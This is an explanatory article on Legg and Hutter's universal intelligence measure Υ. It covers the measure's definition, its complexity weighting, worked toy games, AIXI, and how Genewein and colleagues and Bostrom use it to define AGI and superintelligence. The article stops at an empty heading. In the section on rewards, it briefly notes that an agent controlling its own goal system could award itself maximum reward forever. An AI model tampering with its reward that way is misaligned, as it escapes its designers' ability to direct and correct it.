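# The Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure and its role in AI risk arguments

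## What were Legg and Hutter trying to define, and which ideas does their formula rest on?

Universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is a mathematical measure of how well an agent can achieve goals across every environment that a computer program could describe. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in the mid-2000s, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the fullest account. An agent's score is the sum of the total reward it can expect in each environment, with simpler environments given more weight. No computer can calculate the score exactly, so the measure has mainly been used in theory. Researchers can use it to compare the intelligence of two systems without asking whether either resembles a human or which goal it serves, and writers on the risks of advanced AI have borrowed it for that reason.

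### Why the existing tests would not do

Legg and Hutter started from the complaint that nobody really knows what intelligence is. This causes limited problems when comparing humans, because IQ tests give stable scores that predict academic performance well, whatever they measure. It becomes a bigger problem when comparing a person with a dog, a robot or a learning algorithm.

An IQ score is a position within a population, since psychologists scale the results so that the average person gets 100. A relative score would mean little for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with the technology. The test questions also suit machines poorly. Testers once considered remembering digits and doing sums hallmarks of intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. Unlike a child, a computer could also have separate routines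 for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, and so earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless outside the test.

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) rejected using a separate test for each kind of system, as is done for children and adults. They argued that this approach fails once the systems differ deeply in their senses, speed and surroundings. Research on animals already has this problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a test that relies on sight may underrate them.

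The best-known test of machine intelligence is Alan Turing's, from 1950, in which judges hold a typed conversation and try to work out whether the other party is a human or a computer. To pass, a machine must pretend to be slow at arithmetic, and making typing errors helps, which is why critics call it a test of humanness. The result also depends on the judge. Legg and Hutter cite a case in which a judge took a human for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The test gives only a pass or a fail, but Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale running from the simplest learning program to something far beyond human ability.

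### Seventy definitions and one sentence

To support their own definition of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected 71 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including themselves. They found that the definitions often shared the same features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarized these features as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

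Several older definitions of intelligence fit this one easily. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". David Wechsler, who devised a widely used family of IQ tests, described it as a global ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defines it as skill at achieving whatever a person wants in life, which may be good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another.

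Dearborn does not mention a goal, so Legg and Hutter have to argue that one is implied. They say profit and success make no sense unless there is something to succeed at. They also argue that the stress on learning implies that the agent does not fully know its environment in advance, so intelligence must be an ability to cope with a range of possibilities. Both steps are reasonable, but their definition depends heavily on the first. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers, two of the 35 from psychologists and none of the 18 from reference works and expert bodies. The emphasis on goals seems to be more a habit of AI research than a consensus among everyone who has defined intelligence.

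Legg and Hutter find other definitions harder to reconcile with their own. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. They object that V. A. C. Henmon's definition, "capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", would seem to make a library intelligent. A statement with 52 expert signatories lists reasoning, planning, learning quickly and several more abilities. Legg and Hutter accept the list but treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. Their definition therefore allows for other abilities that humans lack, and it depends only on an agent's performance, not on how the agent works inside.

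They also leave out efficiency, although some AI researchers in the collection included limits on time or resources in their definitions. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would rate it above the human just because its brain was smaller.

### Where the mathematics came from

The dates of the papers suggest that Hutter had the main idea behind the formula before he and Legg collected definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one sentence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the usual account, in which they formalised the sentence afterwards. Hutter had been working at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, on AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward and that no computer can run exactly. His paper of April 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based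 on Algorithmic Complexity*, already contains an "intelligence order relation" that ranks policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions. One policy counts as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward is at least as high, averaged over environments with the simple ones weighted more heavily.

AIXI comes top of this ranking because Hutter constructed the relation to reflect AIXI's equations. He wrote that he firmly believed the ranking tracks intelligence, but he did not claim to have proved it. His later exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, still describes this as a belief yet to be proved.

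Υ turns the ranking into a number. Legg and Hutter introduced it in a two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), which already contained their well-known definition of intelligence, with "general" in front of "ability". Their technical report of April 2006 cited six expert definitions in support, and an eight-page paper and a poster came out the same year. The journal *Minds and Machines* received *Universal Intelligence* in September 2006 and published it online in November 2007, with ten definitions leading up to their own. The list had grown to 71 in a collection dated June 2007, but Legg and Hutter had kept the wording of their own definition.

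So the survey works better as a check on a definition Legg and Hutter already held than as its source. It does show that many others have defined intelligence in similar ways. But Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions in the article because those ten share a perspective, and they grant that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one.

### Agents, environments and rewards

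The terms "agent", "goals" and "a wide range of environments" must have exact meanings before anyone can calculate with the sentence. For the first two, Legg and Hutter used ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever receives those actions and sends back an observation, which is information about what happened, and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing.

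Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment is the coins and whatever tosses them and pays out. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar or nothing.

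With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. The best policy is therefore to guess 1 in every round, which earns an average of 50 cents a round. But the player isn't told that the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads becomes the most likely result, and an intelligent player will notice this from past rounds and switch to guessing 2.

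In the formal version, the agent and environment take turns, building up a history of observations, rewards and actions, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. The agent, π, is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. In the coin game with fair coins, for instance, if the agent guesses 0, μ gives a probability of 1/4 to "no heads, one dollar", 1/2 to "one head, nothing" and 1/4 to "two heads, nothing". The framework doesn't specify what produces the probabilities, so the agent could be an algorithm or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

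Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent a goal. An agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would not work even with a dog or a cat. Legg and Hutter therefore do what animal trainers do, which is to reward the desired behaviour and leave the agent to work out what earns the reward. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but this can lead it to pursue almost anything, because the environment may reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or guessing coin tosses.

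The method has a drawback familiar to animal researchers. An animal that does badly may be unable to solve the task, or it may not have worked out what the task is, and its score does not show which. It is also somewhat artificial for the environment to give rewards. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents and that reward is an interpretation of what has happened. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They made that system part of the environment for convenience, but chose not to put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever.

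### Computable environments and the preference for simple ones

Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean all computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. The widest choice would be every possible rule for assigning probabilities to observations and rewards, but there are uncountably many such rules, and most have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them. Computable environments can still involve chance, because the program only has to calculate probabilities, not predict outcomes. For a series of fair coin tosses, a very short program can state that heads has a probability of one half each time. They add that no known law of physics is uncomputable. If one were found, a computable approximation should still work in most situations.

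Infinitely many environments remain, and it is mathematically impossible to give them all equal weight in an average, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

IQ tests also rely on Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, on the hypothesis that the k-th number is 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. It equals 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), a term that is zero for the first four numbers. With a different multiplier in front of that term, the fifth number could be anything. The data cannot rule out 58, so a test that accepts only 10 is testing whether people use Occam's razor.

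Occam's razor can fail in a single case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or No?". In each of the first twelve rounds, answering yes wins the note. The player doesn't know that in the thirteenth, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes. Yes is still the intelligent answer on the evidence, and a less intelligent player who says no survives by luck. Legg and Hutter therefore want a measure to reward the correct use of the razor on average.

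Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program for them will nearly always be about as long as the string. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The same idea applies to environments. A few lines of code can describe the Two Coins Game, while a program for chess must include all the rules and an opponent.

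The length of a program depends on its language, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, the universal computer for which the programs are written. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a fixed translation program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, changing machines adds at most 1,000 bits to the complexity of any object, but it can still affect how two agents compare.

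The last idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, whom Hutter credits alongside Ockham and Kolmogorov in his review *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Solomonoff's universal prior assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis before any evidence arrives, with higher probabilities for those with shorter programs. In Legg and Hutter's version, each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with 20 bits gets about a millionth. These weights, 2^(−K(μ)), determine how much an agent's success in each environment adds to its Υ score.

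## How does the formula turn an agent's performance into one number?

Legg and Hutter's formula multiplies an agent's value in each environment by the weight of that environment, then adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ), the value of agent π in environment μ, is the total reward the agent can expect there. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), depends only on the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ). The sum runs over every computable environment whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.

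Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved that no single environment is enough to measure intelligence, though using one would be simpler. The proof covers cases where neither agent nor environment involves chance. Whatever total reward an agent earns in such an environment, another agent can earn the same total by replaying the first agent's moves in order and ignoring everything the environment sends back. A measure based on that environment alone would give both agents the same score.

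### Value: the total reward an agent can expect

Agents that earn their rewards at different times are hard to compare. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. An explorer spends 80 rounds trying things out, earning 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 it leads 936 to 900.

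In an example from Legg and Hutter's 2006 paper, which of two agents does better depends on how long they are compared. The first always acts at random and earns half a point a round on average. The second earns nothing for 100 rounds, then one point a round until round 5,000, and then acts at random too. The random agent does better in the short term, the second agent does better in the medium term, and in the long run they earn points at the same rate.

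Researchers in reinforcement learning usually account for when rewards arrive with a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward i rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^i. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and just over 0.004 at 100 rounds. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan much beyond the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 rounds in this case.

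Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed discount rate γ because, however far ahead it makes an agent look, some tasks require looking further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of γ would give a different measure. They considered dividing the reward in round i by i², which makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. They liked this because people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years, but they found something simpler.

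Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards are never negative, so the running total can never fall and must settle somewhere between 0 and 1, so no discount is needed. V is the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, averaged over all the histories that the agent and environment could produce together.

Under this rule, each environment sets its own schedule of rewards. One environment may offer half its total reward in the first round and a quarter in the second. Another may offer nothing for a million rounds and then a single reward of 1. The sum includes both, so a patient agent can get credit for a late reward that a fixed discount rate would have reduced to almost nothing.

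Later writers keep the total finite in different ways. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts γ back into the formula so that the sum is plainly finite, while *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) leaves discounting to the environments, as Legg and Hutter did. Alexander requires only that every agent's total converge to a finite number, and he allows negative rewards. With negative rewards, an agent that stops playing as soon as it has earned 1 may end up better or worse off than one that continues, and which of them seems more intelligent depends on how much one dislikes risk. Legg and Hutter avoid this question because, without negative rewards, continuing can never lower the total.

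### Why the weight halves with each bit

Another reason to admit only computable environments is that an environment no program can describe has no K and therefore no weight. Legg and Hutter add that most such environments would have little structure for an agent to learn from. The computable environments can all go into a numbered list, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the environment's number in the list.

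Each additional bit in a program doubles the number of possible strings, so Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each bit. The weight equals the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1/32 for a particular 5-bit program and 1/128 for a particular 7-bit program. On the kind of reference machine they use, no valid program is the beginning of another, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1. The agent's value in each environment also lies between 0 and 1, so Υ does too.

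Legg and Hutter consider halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity the natural choice, and it lets them use the established theory of Solomonoff's prior. Occam's razor alone does not require halving, since dividing the weight by four would also favour simple environments, only more steeply. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* defines a family of intelligence measures, one for every set of non-negative weights, and treats 2^(−K(μ)) as the standard member.

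The formula weights each environment by its complexity, but a complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They imagine a very complex environment that always gives the highest possible reward, whatever the agent does. Predicting what will happen next may be hopeless, but an agent that does nothing performs perfectly, so by their definition no environment is easier.

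Legg and Hutter weight an environment by its full complexity, even when parts of it have no effect on reward, because an agent applies Occam's razor to hypotheses about how the whole world works. An environment that gives every agent full reward adds the same small amount to every score, so its weight doesn't affect comparisons between agents.

In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) argues for weighting environments by difficulty instead, measured by the complexity of a policy that does acceptably well. He points out that an environment's complexity is roughly an upper limit on this difficulty, so a simple environment cannot require a very complex solution, though a complex environment can have a very simple one. The environments with the largest weights in Υ therefore all have fairly short solutions, although an agent may need a long time to find them.

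### Two games worked through

Legg and Hutter describe a game with two actions, up and down, and no observations apart from the reward. In round k, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its last two actions differed and nothing if they were the same. It must act twice before it can receive a reward, so the first possible reward is 1/8, in round 3. The possible reward halves each round after that, and the total over all rounds is at most 1/4.

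An agent that alternates between up and down earns the full 1/4. One that acts at random changes its action half the time and earns 1/8 on average. One that repeats the same action forever earns nothing.

A repetition game gives the same rewards as the alternation game, but when the last two actions were the same. Suppose the alternation game has a complexity of 5 bits and the repetition game 7 bits. These lengths are invented, since the real ones depend on the reference machine. The weights are then 1/32 and 1/128, and the random agent's score from the two games is (1/32 × 1/8) + (1/128 × 1/8), or 5/1024. This is a partial score because Υ also includes every other environment.

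| Agent | Value in the alternation game | Value in the repetition game | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alternates | 1/4 | 0 | 8/1024 |
| Acts at random | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/1024 |
| Always repeats | 0 | 1/4 | 2/1024 |
| Tries alternating, then adapts | 1/4 | 1/8 | 9/1024 |

The alternator and the repeater are equally rigid, and each is perfect in one game and useless in the other. The alternator scores higher only because its game is less complex and so has more weight. If both games had a complexity of 5 bits, the alternator, the repeater and the random agent would all score 8/1024. If the games' actual complexities were swapped, the repeater would beat the alternator. The choice of reference machine therefore matters, because it determines those complexities.

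The last agent in the table learns. It starts with up, then down. If it receives a reward in round 3, it keeps alternating; otherwise, it repeats its last action from then on. In the repetition game, it misses the first reward, which is 1/8, but collects all the later ones, which also add up to 1/8.

A learner that tried repeating first would score only 6/1024, because it would miss the first reward in the game that counts for more. So the formula gives a higher score to an agent that tries the simpler hypothesis first and drops it when the evidence contradicts it. Only an agent that knew in advance which game it was in could earn the full 10/1024.

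The same reasoning applies to the complete sum, Υ, which Legg and Hutter showed in 2006 equals an agent's value in a single environment that mixes all the others in proportion to their weights. The score is like an agent's average result on games drawn by a lottery in which simpler games have more tickets. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score.

### Where some sample agents would rank

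Legg and Hutter check whether Υ gives sensible results by comparing several imaginary agents and one real machine. They rank an agent that always acts at random lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. It still scores above zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, and random actions are sometimes the right ones.

An agent that tries to do badly can score much lower. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so both need the same skill. With symmetric weights, the random agent would score 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

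Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high value in the chess environment. But chess has a small weight, and Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to do badly everywhere else because it can only play chess, so they conclude that its score is very low. They do not say whether it would beat the random agent, and neither answer follows from their argument, because a rigid program can happen to suit an unfamiliar game, as the repeater suits the repetition game.

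Legg and Hutter rank a simple learner above both the random agent and Deep Blue. The learner keeps a table of its observations, the actions it took after them and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter say it is "immediately clear" that many environments have some structure such an agent could use, and they expect it to do better than the random agent in almost all environments. Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

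The table learner cannot master the alternation game because the right action depends on its previous action, which its table does not record. A learner with more memory keeps records for the last two actions, observations and rewards, and Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

Legg and Hutter next consider an agent that plans ahead, using a playground slide as an example. At the bottom of the slide, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. Once at the top, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and receives 16 times the reward that resting would have given in that round. Although all the rewards halve from one round to the next, climbing and sliding still earns more than five times as much as resting for two rounds. The planning agent climbs because it adds its estimates for the next two rewards, while an agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom.

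Only AIXI's place at the top of this ranking has been proved, and the proof follows directly from how Hutter defined AIXI. For the other agents, Legg and Hutter argue that a more flexible agent will do better "in general".

Legg and Hutter's slide game shows why this is not a proof. Suppose the table learner has settled on resting, as they expect, and climbs only when it picks that action at random, one turn in 20. From then on, an agent that acts entirely at random would get about 2.7 times as much reward, because it climbs half the time. The table learner may well make up for this in other environments, but proving it would require adding up the weighted gains and losses, which Legg and Hutter do not do.

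The argument for the learner with more memory has a similar gap. Legg and Hutter reason that it can adapt to any pattern that the table learner can. But a longer history has more possible combinations, and the agent needs experience of each one, so it may learn a simple pattern more slowly. If built exactly as they describe, it would even struggle in the alternation game, because its records include the exact rewards of the last two rounds and no two wins give the same reward. After a win, it would be in a situation it had never seen before, with no record to consult. Leaving rewards out of the table would solve this, but the claim still needs more checking than "immediately clear" suggests.

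Later descriptions of the ranking sound more certain. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) again considers a number of basic environments and simple agents, and concludes that Υ "correctly orders" the agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to estimate Υ by sampling, says "it can be shown" that the measure orders simple adaptive agents sensibly. The ordering is plausible, but a few examples cannot establish it, because Υ is a sum over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to work out in theory which scores higher.

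Legg and Hutter could not place humans in the ranking either. A person should be able to spot and exploit the pattern in an extremely simple environment, but they thought it hard to know how well a person would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and most computable environments would send streams of symbols unlike sights or sounds. They wondered whether people might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms, and said the question could be answered only by experiment.

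Treating a person as an agent in the formula is also a problem, because Υ assumes a fixed policy that starts each environment afresh, while people remember earlier tests. For this reason, Alexander warns that his own comparison of agents, which makes the same assumption, is not really appropriate for human beings.

### How far simple environments dominate

Because the weight halves with each additional bit of complexity, an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits can add less than 10^(−301) to an agent's score. Failing completely in that environment would have no noticeable effect on the score. About 10^298 such environments would carry as much weight as a single environment of 10 bits.

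Legg and Hutter knew that short programs would contribute "by far the greatest" share of the sum. They present this as convenient, since a tester could start with the shortest programs and work upwards. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), however, includes the criticism that the formula gives the simplest problems a very high weight and uses this weighting in place of a real measure of difficulty. *AI Evaluation* (2014) adds that giving so much weight to very small environments makes the result depend heavily on the reference machine.

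In the sharpest version of the objection, Alexander writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in those of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its score. The first claim is true because only finitely many programs are 100 bits or shorter, while infinitely many are longer. He gives no calculation for the second.

Alexander's complaint concerns the combined weight of all the complex environments, although a defender of the measure could fairly reply that any one of them should count for very little. Υ measures general ability, and a large weight on chess would give Deep Blue a high score for a single skill.

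The defender has a better answer here. As programs get longer, each one counts for less, but there are also more of them. Hernández-Orallo calculated the combined weight of the environments at each level of complexity and found that it depends on the language the programs are written in. In an extremely wasteful language, with only one program of each length, the combined weight halves with each additional bit, and all environments above 100 bits together weigh about 10^(−30). In more efficient languages, the number of programs grows almost fast enough to cancel the halving.

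One of Hernández-Orallo's examples is a language whose programs are strings of characters, with one character reserved to mark the end. If every program describes a different environment and each character takes up 4 bits, environments with programs longer than 100 bits have about 20 percent of the total weight. If each character takes up 12 bits, they have 99.8 percent. He also cites a proof that the average complexity of an environment is infinite under Legg and Hutter's weights.

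So Alexander's figure of 100 bits is not a fixed boundary, and an agent that failed in every complex environment could lose a large part of its score. A weaker version of his objection still holds, because the weights have a finite total. For any reference machine, the environments above some level of complexity together have less than, say, 1 percent of the weight, so a finite but possibly enormous number of environments determines nearly the whole score. Many of the complex environments may also be simple games with irrelevant detail added, in which an agent could do well without being able to handle anything complicated.

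Hernández-Orallo's own objection is that, wherever the boundary lies and however efficient the language, the combined weight must eventually fall as complexity rises, so easier problems count for more than harder ones. People testing someone on a range of problems would normally give the hard ones more weight, or at least the same. He prefers to decide first how much each level of difficulty should count, then choose the tasks within it. If all levels counted equally, an agent that could solve every task up to twice the difficulty would get twice the score.

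He also shows that two agents can have equal totals although one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. Which agent is preferable depends on what the tester wants to know, but Legg and Hutter fix the weighting in advance. Someone who cares about one particular complex environment would have to look at the agent's value there, because it can't be worked out from Υ.

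## What does the measure say a superintelligence is?

Legg and Hutter present AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ score, under the heading "A super intelligent agent". But no computer can run AIXI, so nobody could build a superintelligence by that standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word less strictly, for systems far more capable than humans, and treats AIXI as the limit that such systems could approach. Its 14 authors, all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, include Legg and Hutter.

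### Why AIXI comes out on top

Υ is the reward an agent can expect from a lottery that picks each environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and doesn't reveal which one it has picked. The weights add up to less than 1, so the lottery also needs some blank tickets, which lead to an environment that never gives a reward. If ξ (xi) stands for the lottery as a whole, then

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

This equation holds even though the agent chooses its own actions. The probability of any history is the agent's probabilities for its actions multiplied by the environment's probabilities for its responses. The agent's probabilities depend only on the history, so for a given history they are the same in every environment.

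Finding the agent with the highest Υ therefore means finding the best policy for a single environment, ξ, whose probabilities the formula fixes in advance. The best policy always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing well afterwards. AIXI is the agent that does this in ξ. After a history h, it takes the action a that gives the highest value of

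max over π of Σ w(μ | h) × V(π, μ | h, a)

Here w(μ | h) is the weight AIXI currently gives to environment μ. It starts at 2^(−K(μ)), and AIXI multiplies it by the probability under μ of the agent's observations and rewards so far, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. V(π, μ | h, a) is the future reward the agent can expect in μ if it takes action a now and follows policy π from then on. The agent must use the same π in every environment because it doesn't know which one it is in.

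The Two Coins Game shows how the weights change. Suppose AIXI considers only two possibilities, that both coins are fair or that each lands heads three-quarters of the time. If the biased version takes 3 more bits to describe, it starts with an eighth of the fair version's weight. Two heads have a probability of 1/4 with fair coins and 9/16 with biased ones, so each round of two heads multiplies the relative weight of the biased version by 2.25. After two such rounds in a row, the fair version still has more weight, and AIXI should keep guessing 1. After three, the biased version has about 1.4 times the fair version's weight, and 2 becomes the better guess.

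If the alternation and repetition games were the only environments, the rule would produce the agent that tries alternating and then adapts. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It explores when the information is likely to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

No agent can beat the adapter's combined score of 9/1024, but the agent that always repeats its action does better in the repetition game. Likewise, AIXI is the best agent on average but not necessarily in any given environment. The average depends on the reference machine, and with an unfavourable one AIXI can do badly even at simple tasks.

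The argument assumes that a best policy exists, but Legg and Hutter's rule for rewards does not guarantee one. Suppose a button gives a reward of 1 − 2^(−n) if the agent first presses it in round n, and nothing after that. Waiting one more round always earns slightly more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so for every policy there is a better one. The game satisfies the rule because the total reward never exceeds 1. Genewein and colleagues include a time limit or a discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, and either would solve the problem. Without one, we may only be able to say that some agents come as close as you like to the upper limit on scores.

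### Why no computer can run it

AIXI needs the Kolmogorov complexity (K) of every environment, but no program can calculate K in general. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to check strings one by one until it found one with a complexity of more than a million bits, and print it. But because a program of little more than 10,000 bits printed that string, the string's complexity could not be more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

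Running all the short programs to see what they produce doesn't help, because some never finish and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

Legg and Hutter add that AIXI would be practically impossible to run even if K were computable, because it would have to plan over too many possible futures. With only two possible actions and two possible responses, each round can go in four ways, and 20 rounds can go in more than a trillion ways. AIXI would have to consider all these futures, and longer ones, in infinitely many environments.

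Computers can run approximations of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but say that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence. They also mention more sophisticated versions that researchers are still developing.

AIXI's incomputability also limits what its score covers. Υ includes only computable environments, so none of them can contain AIXI or another agent like it. AIXI therefore cannot model itself as part of the world, and its score does not measure how it would deal with another such agent. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for both.

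### A continuum with an end

The measure suggests a simple definition of a superintelligence as an agent with a very high Υ score. This definition does not mention human skills, senses or professions. The measure puts every agent on one scale, from random programs to simple learners to AIXI. Unlike an IQ, the score is absolute. It depends only on performance, so a large enough lookup table of stored responses could come close to the maximum.

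Genewein and colleagues use the scale to organise their account of how AI might develop. They place three kinds of system on it, in ascending order: AGI (artificial general intelligence), ASI (artificial superintelligence) and AIXI.

They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They note that current AI models already surpass humans in many respects but are not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

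Their standard for ASI is much higher, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that interest people. This rules out systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because each is superhuman in only one domain. To make the standard more concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group, perhaps working ten times faster.

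The definition includes the date because humans become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on technology, a group of humans could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that gains almost nothing from working with a large group of humans. They decided against this, partly because it would set an even higher standard and partly because it could suggest that humans had become obsolete, even though people would still be needed to decide which results were worth having.

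They set no Υ score at which AGI or ASI begins. They argue that, on a continuum, an intuitive description of each and a significant difference between their scores are enough. They also say that their use of the measure is "not literal" and is meant to show what happens as one judges intelligence on larger and larger classes of tasks.

This is a reasonable way to write about the future of AI, but the measure contributes little to the definitions. AGI and ASI are defined by comparison with human performance, while Υ supplies the idea of a continuum and the endpoint beyond ASI. Nobody has calculated a score for any such system, so the "significant difference" between AGI and ASI is an assumption. It doesn't follow from the definitions, because the tasks that interest people are a small selection from all computable environments, and a system could excel at them without doing especially well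 at the rest. The assumption is still plausible, since a system that outperformed whole research fields would probably also be good at spotting patterns in unfamiliar environments.

Speed, which is part of their description of ASI, also has no effect on Υ. The environment waits for the agent to act, so an agent that took a year over each action would score the same as one that made the same choices in a second each. A system that differed from an AGI only in being ten times faster would therefore be no more intelligent on this measure.

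Genewein and colleagues recognise that the range of all computable environments may be too wide for comparisons with humans. One could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the results that make AIXI the endpoint. One could instead keep every environment and give more weight to the relevant ones. Either choice would bring back the dependence on human interests that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

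They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished AI model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no experience, while a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A fair comparison would match AIXI against the method used to train the model, or match the trained model against AIXI after it had received the same training data. Even then, a specialised method might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to win only as the tests approach the full range of environments.

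### Bostrom's human yardstick

Other definitions of superintelligence compare it with humans. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers, *The Singularity*, 2010). In a widely used modern version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest.

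Bostrom's definition has a practical advantage over Υ, because people can check parts of it by comparing a machine with human chess players, programmers or mathematicians, without knowing the complexity of anything. But the definition doesn't specify how much better is "greatly" or which domains are of interest, while Υ gives every environment an exact weight once someone has chosen a reference machine. Bostrom's definition is also only a condition to meet. It has no scale or upper end, so it doesn't give a position to either AIXI or a system slightly better than the best human experts at everything.

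The two definitions could also disagree about a particular system. A machine might outperform every human expert because it knows a great deal about the human world, yet learn slowly when faced with meaningless symbols. Bostrom's definition would count it as superintelligent, though its Υ score might be modest. An exceptional learner with no knowledge of the world could score very highly on Υ and still do worse than an ordinary lawyer or doctor on its first day, because it would not yet know any law or medicine.

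Bostrom also describes a "speed superintelligence", which can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster, but it would have the same Υ score as the human.

### No mark for human ability

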